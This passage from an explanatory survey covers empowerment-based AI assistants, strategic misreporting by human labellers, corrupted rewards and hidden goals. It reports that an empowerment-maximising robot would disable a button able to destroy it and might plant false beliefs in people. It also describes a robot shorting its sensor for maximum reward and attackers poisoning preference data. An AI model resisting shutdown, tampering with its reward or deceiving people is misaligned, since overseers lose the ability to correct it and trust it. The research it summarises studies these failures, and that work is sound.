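where e is about 2.718. An assistant that increases empowerment therefore raises the minimum that this bound guarantees. The theorem assumes that the person could have any reward function with equal probability and can eventually reach every state. It also assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with a positive β, so the justification for ignoring goals still depends on an assumption about rationality. And because the guarantee is an average over all possible goals, it doesn't protect a particular person with a particular goal.

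*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well and then mispredict what the programmer wants next. Ellis and colleagues train theirs to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Predictable text carries little information about the future, so the programmer loses little control by leaving it to the assistant.

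The training data consists of finished programs. A language model calculates the probability of the text that follows a random point in each program, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch from that point whose probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.50, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant suggests the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

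In tests with a language model as the programmer, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved by the pair with the smallest assistant, compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants (%) | 78 | 22 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
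| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted (%) | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The empowering assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so the study can't separate the effect of stopping at the right place from the effect of stopping sooner on the preference for it. In the simulations, limiting the untrained assistant to shorter suggestions raised acceptance but led to fewer correct programs, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday code.

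The method also depends on what programmers usually write. If nearly everyone sorts a list in ascending order, the assistant will complete the line that way, even for the rare programmer who wants descending order. The assistant doesn't infer this programmer's goal, but it assumes their next step is typical.

### When more options do harm

Some goals require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child and then have far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that valued only the number of choices might discourage them. Du and colleagues saw a simple case of this in Lunar Lander, where a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing. In an assistance game, by contrast, the assistant keeps options open only until it learns the goal.

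Extra options can also harm a person who chooses badly. Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 to the person with the box, the hall is worth 0, and a cellar with a broken staircase is worth −5. The kitchen door is open, and the helper could open the cellar door too. This would raise the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, the expected value of their choice would fall only from 0.73 to 0.72. With a β of 0.2, it would fall from 0.55 to −0.24. The helper therefore needs some idea of β to know how dangerous it is to open the cellar door.

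Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that takes the person's mistakes into account. For each goal the person might have, the assistant estimates the probability C that they would achieve it, given how they really behave. It then calculates

power = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can achieve any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has none.

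This changes how many options an assistant should offer. If each option satisfies a different goal, the best number for a Boltzmann-rational person is about e^β − 1. For a β of 2, that is about six:

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |

Ordinary empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, even as the person becomes more likely to pick the wrong one. The new measure avoids this without requiring the assistant to identify the person's goal, but the assistant now needs a correct planner, meaning a model of how people with each goal behave.

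In a small simulated test, a robot that maximised this measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out other consequences mathematically. If a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and doesn't much mind waiting, the robot should ask them to confirm an order once. It should then obey, because a person whose orders never take effect can't achieve anything through the robot. The robot can also count "the door is sealed for good" as a possible goal, which partly answers the worry about closing options.

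They also find that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. An assistant can therefore have a reason to resist shutdown even if its only objective is to increase people's power.

### Gains for one person and losses for another

When several people share a space, giving one person more control can leave another with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this on small grids with a user, an assistant that helped only the user, and a bystander with goals of their own. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence over future states than with an assistant that acted at random.

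| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment (%) | Infers the user's goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| push or pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| move any box | 31 | 58 |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander could get in the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander moved at random, so its calculation already accounted for this interference.

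One assistant harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's target, where it couldn't pull them back, and by staying on the target itself. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander there too. This outcome counts as a loss only in comparison with random moves, which would sometimes have freed the bystander, so the percentages depend partly on the choice of comparison.

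Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the measure doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

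In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose a rule that protects the people with the least power. If person i has Iᵢ bits, the group's score is

score = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iᵢ)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so the score is 0. If one of them loses their last bit, their term alone becomes 1, and the score is negative however much the other gains. With three people the protection is weaker. One person's loss of their last bit can raise the score if the other two each go from 1 bit to more than 2. Setting ξ to 2 would prevent this, but designers have to choose ξ, just as they have to choose the weights in a sum.

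Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the rule on groups of people. They also expect it to have some troubling effects. For example, the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them coordinate and so achieve more of their goals.

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid, an assistant that had wrongly put a block on the target could have cleared the target by switching to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham describe a gradual version, in which the assistant weights each goal in the power measure by how likely it currently thinks the person is to have that goal. With equal weights, it would keep every option open. As it learned more, it would concentrate on the likely goals and become more like the assistant in an assistance game, with the same need to interpret the person's behaviour correctly.

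## Adversarial principals and corrupted signals

Behaviour is hardest to interpret when something works against the assistant. The term "adversarial" covers several such situations, which need different defences. A person may defeat their own goal, exaggerate their wishes to sway a shared assistant, hide a goal, or want something that harms others. A faulty sensor or an outsider may also corrupt the signal from an honest person. The worst-case opponent in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* differs somewhat from all of these because it picks each goal after studying past play.

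### A principal who defeats their own goal

Someone who reliably walks away from the room they want behaves exactly like a competent person who wants the other room. The helper can't learn which room the person wants by watching for longer, so it needs another kind of evidence.

The helper can learn whether a person is self-defeating by watching them do a task whose goal it already knows, like those that Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate β. Suppose the helper again starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person's β is −2 rather than 2. Someone asks the person to go to the storeroom, but they step towards the kitchen. The probability that they are self-defeating rises to 0.65, and a second such step raises it to 0.93. If the person later walks towards the kitchen of their own accord, the helper should open the storeroom door.

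*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses known goals on a larger scale. It trains a separate model of behaviour for each possible goal, from recordings of agents pursuing that goal, and then checks which model best matches a new agent's moves. In a small simulated maze, this almost perfectly identified the goals of agents that consistently favoured certain routes. A method that learned how to reach each goal by trial and error, without the recordings, did little better than chance.

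The helper could also look for a cause, such as swapped signs on the doors. Or it could ask the person which room they want, although someone who defeats their own goals might also name the wrong room. All these tests need at least one signal that the person's bias doesn't reverse.

### Exaggerated wishes

Suppose an assistant sets the thermostat for three people who want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and it uses the average of their reports. If all three are honest, it chooses 20. If the third person reports 28 instead, the average becomes 22, which is the temperature that person wants.

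The others can exaggerate too. If the thermostat accepts reports from 10 to 30 degrees, the person who wants 18 ends up reporting 10 and the person who wants 22 reports 30. The average is 20 again, but the assistant is now badly wrong about what two of the three people want, and neither of them can report honestly without moving the average further from the temperature they want.

The median stays at 20 whether the third person reports 22 or 28. They could change it only by reporting less than 20, which would make the room colder. Nobody else can gain by lying either. But the median doesn't reflect how far the other preferred temperatures are from it. If three people want 18, 18 and 27, the median is 18. If discomfort is the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, their total discomfort is 81 at the median and only 54 at the average, which is 21.

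Another solution is to keep the average but charge people for the discomfort their reports cause others. In the original example, the best temperature for the first two people is 19, where their total discomfort is 2. The third person's honest report moves the temperature to 20 and raises that total to 4, so the third person pays 2. Reporting 28 would raise the first two people's total discomfort to 20, so the third person would pay 18 to avoid a discomfort of 4. Honesty is therefore the better choice, provided that people can put a price on their discomfort and will accept the charges.

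### Why lying is hard to prevent

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to an assistant that serves several people. Each person has a private reward function, and the assistant tries to maximise a combined reward, such as the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may have a reason to mislead the assistant.

The paper applies a voting theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. A decision rule is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people's preferences can take any form, the only straightforward rules are those that let one person choose from a menu, those that consider only two outcomes, and random mixtures of these. The theorem doesn't apply to the median thermostat because everyone has one favourite temperature and likes other temperatures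 less the further they are from it. Preferences about more complicated tasks often don't have this shape.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same main title, show how to manipulate a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy inference. The robot infers a reward function under which its own behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. With N demonstrators, someone who wants the robot's behaviour to have features f should therefore demonstrate

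N·f − (the sum of the others' features)

or come as close to this as possible. For the thermostat, the formula gives 3 × 22 − 18 − 20 = 28. A computer can find the best misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation is no protection. In the earlier paper's grid experiment with two people, honesty was best when their tastes largely overlapped, but lying was better when they wanted different things.

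### Making a false demonstration expensive

Lying about a preference is less attractive if the liar bears the consequences of the lie. Suppose three housemates vote on where to keep a box, with ties broken at random. One of them values the kitchen at 0.5, the storeroom at 0.4 and the garage at 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for the storeroom and one for the garage. If the first housemate votes honestly for the kitchen, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average, while a dishonest vote for the storeroom secures 0.4.

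Now suppose each housemate votes by using their chosen room for a while, and this period matters as much to them as the final decision. The honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the dishonest one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so voting honestly is better. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in votes like this, with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences for which a voter can gain by lying falls from one third to one ninth.

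They also prove that honesty is always best if the demonstration matters enough. If rewards can't exceed M and every inferior choice is worse than the best one by at least γ, the demonstration must have more than M/γ times the weight of the robot's later actions. With M = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is 10 times the weight. In their grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest only at a weight of about 100. This condition is hard to meet for an assistant that watches someone briefly and then works for them for years.

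Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from its conversations, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. Suppose a robot must choose between the kitchen, storeroom and garage, which are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The storeroom has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which gives people a reason to choose options in order of preference. The robot then picks an option partly at random, favouring those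 that people ranked highly. This limits the worst-case loss, but in the example the robot would choose the storeroom only about 30 per cent of the time.

### Training a model on many people's preferences

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem when people compare pairs of a model's outputs. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Two existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single labeller can make the trained policy almost worthless to the group by falsely claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. Training then favours this feature at the expense of what people want.

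A fully strategyproof method can be just as bad for the group. By the voting theorem, it must follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows a labeller who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while nine others value A at 0 and B at 1. It picks A, which has an average value of 0.1, although B has an average value of almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

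Their own method allows a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature and takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The method builds on a 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin about when median rules are strategyproof.

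With d features and n comparisons from each labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). The average reward that the group loses is at most roughly

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from errors in the estimates. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same, so the total rises eightfold.

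These guarantees require a policy that can vary each feature independently. A language model can't always do this, since a very short answer can't also be very thorough. The guarantees also require the median weight to be close to the average weight. If 60 of 100 people don't care about allergy warnings and the other 40 need them, the median is zero and the method gives the warnings no weight. Limiting the gain from lying also requires comparisons that cover every kind of behaviour a dishonest labeller could cause, not just the best behaviour.

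Other researchers reward honesty with payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. They also discuss work by Hao and Duan, who give more weight over time to labellers who prove accurate.

### Faulty and tampered signals

Sometimes the people are honest but the signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives every state a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The model also covers an assistant that consistently misreads its supervisor's actions in some state.

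If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, the half-maximal regret bound applies. The paper therefore assumes that at most q states are corrupt, and that designers may have made some others safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory. Even under these assumptions, an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. It learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other reading to check the one from the shower against.

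The agent can do much better if it can learn about the shower from somewhere else, for example from a supervisor's actions or a careful human evaluation. The paper proves that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If at most two states are corrupt, five readings are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority even if the two false readings agree.

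This works because a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect readings taken in the hall. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the robot belongs in the shower, every room gives the same false reading and the vote doesn't help. The paper acknowledges that errors by irrational supervisors probably need different assumptions. Cross-checking therefore protects well against local faults, but not against a person's consistent bias.

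If the agent can't cross-check, it can choose at random among states that look good enough, a method called quantilisation. Suppose 100 states look good and four of them are corrupt. A random choice picks a corrupt state 4 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that always picks the highest observed reward may end up in a corrupt state permanently. However, quantilisation often misses the best state.

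An outsider can also tamper with the comparisons that developers use for training. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and an attacker replaces a tenth of the data with votes for B, so that support for A falls to 49.5 per cent. The data would look the same if only 45 per cent preferred A and nine tenths of the replacement votes were for A. Developers can't distinguish these cases by collecting more data, so a guarantee has to allow for some error that depends on the corrupted fraction. The same attack wouldn't hide a clear preference, since it would reduce an 80 per cent majority only to 72 per cent.

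Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several 2024 methods designed to tolerate such attacks. Mandal and colleagues allow the attacker to change both the votes and the descriptions of the behaviour that people compared, while two other groups consider only reversed votes. Incentives for honesty don't help here, because the attacker may not care what the trained model does for them.

### Principals who hide their goals

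People can have good reasons to hide a goal. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy that must keep an assassin from learning which of five places it is heading for. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) treats hiding a goal as a way to protect privacy.

Masters and Sardina consider an observer who thinks a goal is more likely the less a person has strayed from the shortest route to it. The person can make a false goal look more likely than the true one, or just keep the two equally likely. But once they come within a certain distance of the true goal, it always looks the most likely. If there is one false goal, that distance is

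r = (c + a − b) / 2

where a is the distance from the start to the true goal, b is the distance from the start to the false goal, and c is the distance between the goals. With several false goals, the smallest r applies.

If the kitchen and the storeroom are each 10 steps from the start and 8 steps apart, r is 4, so someone who wants the kitchen can keep the helper uncertain until they are 4 steps from it. If the storeroom is instead 8 steps beyond the kitchen on the same route, r is 0, and the helper learns that the kitchen was the goal only when the person stops there.

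This kind of deception can require only a small detour. On 50 problems set on maps from video games, the best deceptive routes hid the goal for as long as possible and were on average 15 per cent longer than the shortest routes. Walking to a false goal first made the trip 74 per cent longer. But the observer in these tests didn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that someone who saw the same trick repeatedly might learn to recognise it.

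Strange behaviour can even make a standard goal recogniser more confident. The fault is in a widely used formula, which scores each goal by

1 / (1 + exp(β·extra steps))

and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and a person's route so far involves no extra steps if they want the kitchen and 2 if they want the storeroom. The kitchen gets a probability of 0.81. If the person then walks in a circle for 4 steps, the extra steps become 4 and 6, and the probability rises to 0.88, although the circle served neither goal.

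*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes a formula that brings the goals' probabilities closer together, without changing their order, as behaviour makes less sense under every goal. In the example, lowering β to 0.25 after the circle would reduce the kitchen's probability to 0.60. Very low confidence can also be a sign of possible deception. However, a person who walks straight towards a false goal looks perfectly rational until they turn, so this defence works better against erratic behaviour than against well-planned deception.

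Designers can also change the layout of a building so that routes to different goals separate sooner. This helps with honest people, but Masters and Sardina point out that it can let a deceptive person start imitating a false goal sooner.

According to *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), most earlier research on hidden goals assumed an observer who can't interfere. An assistant can interfere, so if it suspects deception, it can ask a question, wait, or give only help that would do no harm under any likely goal. It still needs some idea of how common deception is.

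### Goals that harm other people

In the two-player assistance game, other people count only as far as the principal cares about them. Suppose the person with the box is stealing it from a neighbour, and the box is worth 3 to the thief and 10 to the neighbour. An assistant that correctly infers the goal opens the door. Better inference only makes the assistant more useful to the thief, and an off switch doesn't help because the thief has no reason to press it.

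One fix is to treat everyone the assistant affects as a principal. Fickinger and colleagues argue that systems such as driverless cars and parole algorithms already affect many people, so a model with one person and one machine doesn't describe them well. An assistant that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards values the theft at 3 − 10 = −7 and refuses to help.

An assistant that maximises the sum of people's rewards can still sacrifice one person to a group. If ten people each gain 2 by blocking a neighbour's drive and the neighbour loses 10, the total is +10 and the assistant helps them. An assistant that maximises the reward of the worst-off person would refuse, but it would also refuse if the neighbour lost only 0.1. Someone also has to decide whose rewards count. The assistant has no evidence of what a neighbour wants if they have never met, and a neighbour who has met it may exaggerate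 the harm to block a plan they dislike.

Designers could instead give fixed rules priority over the principal's wishes. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicts between users' preferences and legal or institutional constraints as one of the main challenges in alignment. An assistant can follow a rule against helping with theft without accurately estimating the neighbour's loss, but it still has to recognise theft.

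A thief who knows the rule will ask for the door without mentioning whose box it is. The assistant then has to judge how likely theft is. If helping an honest person is worth 1 and helping a thief is worth −7, the assistant should open the door only if the probability of theft is below one in eight.
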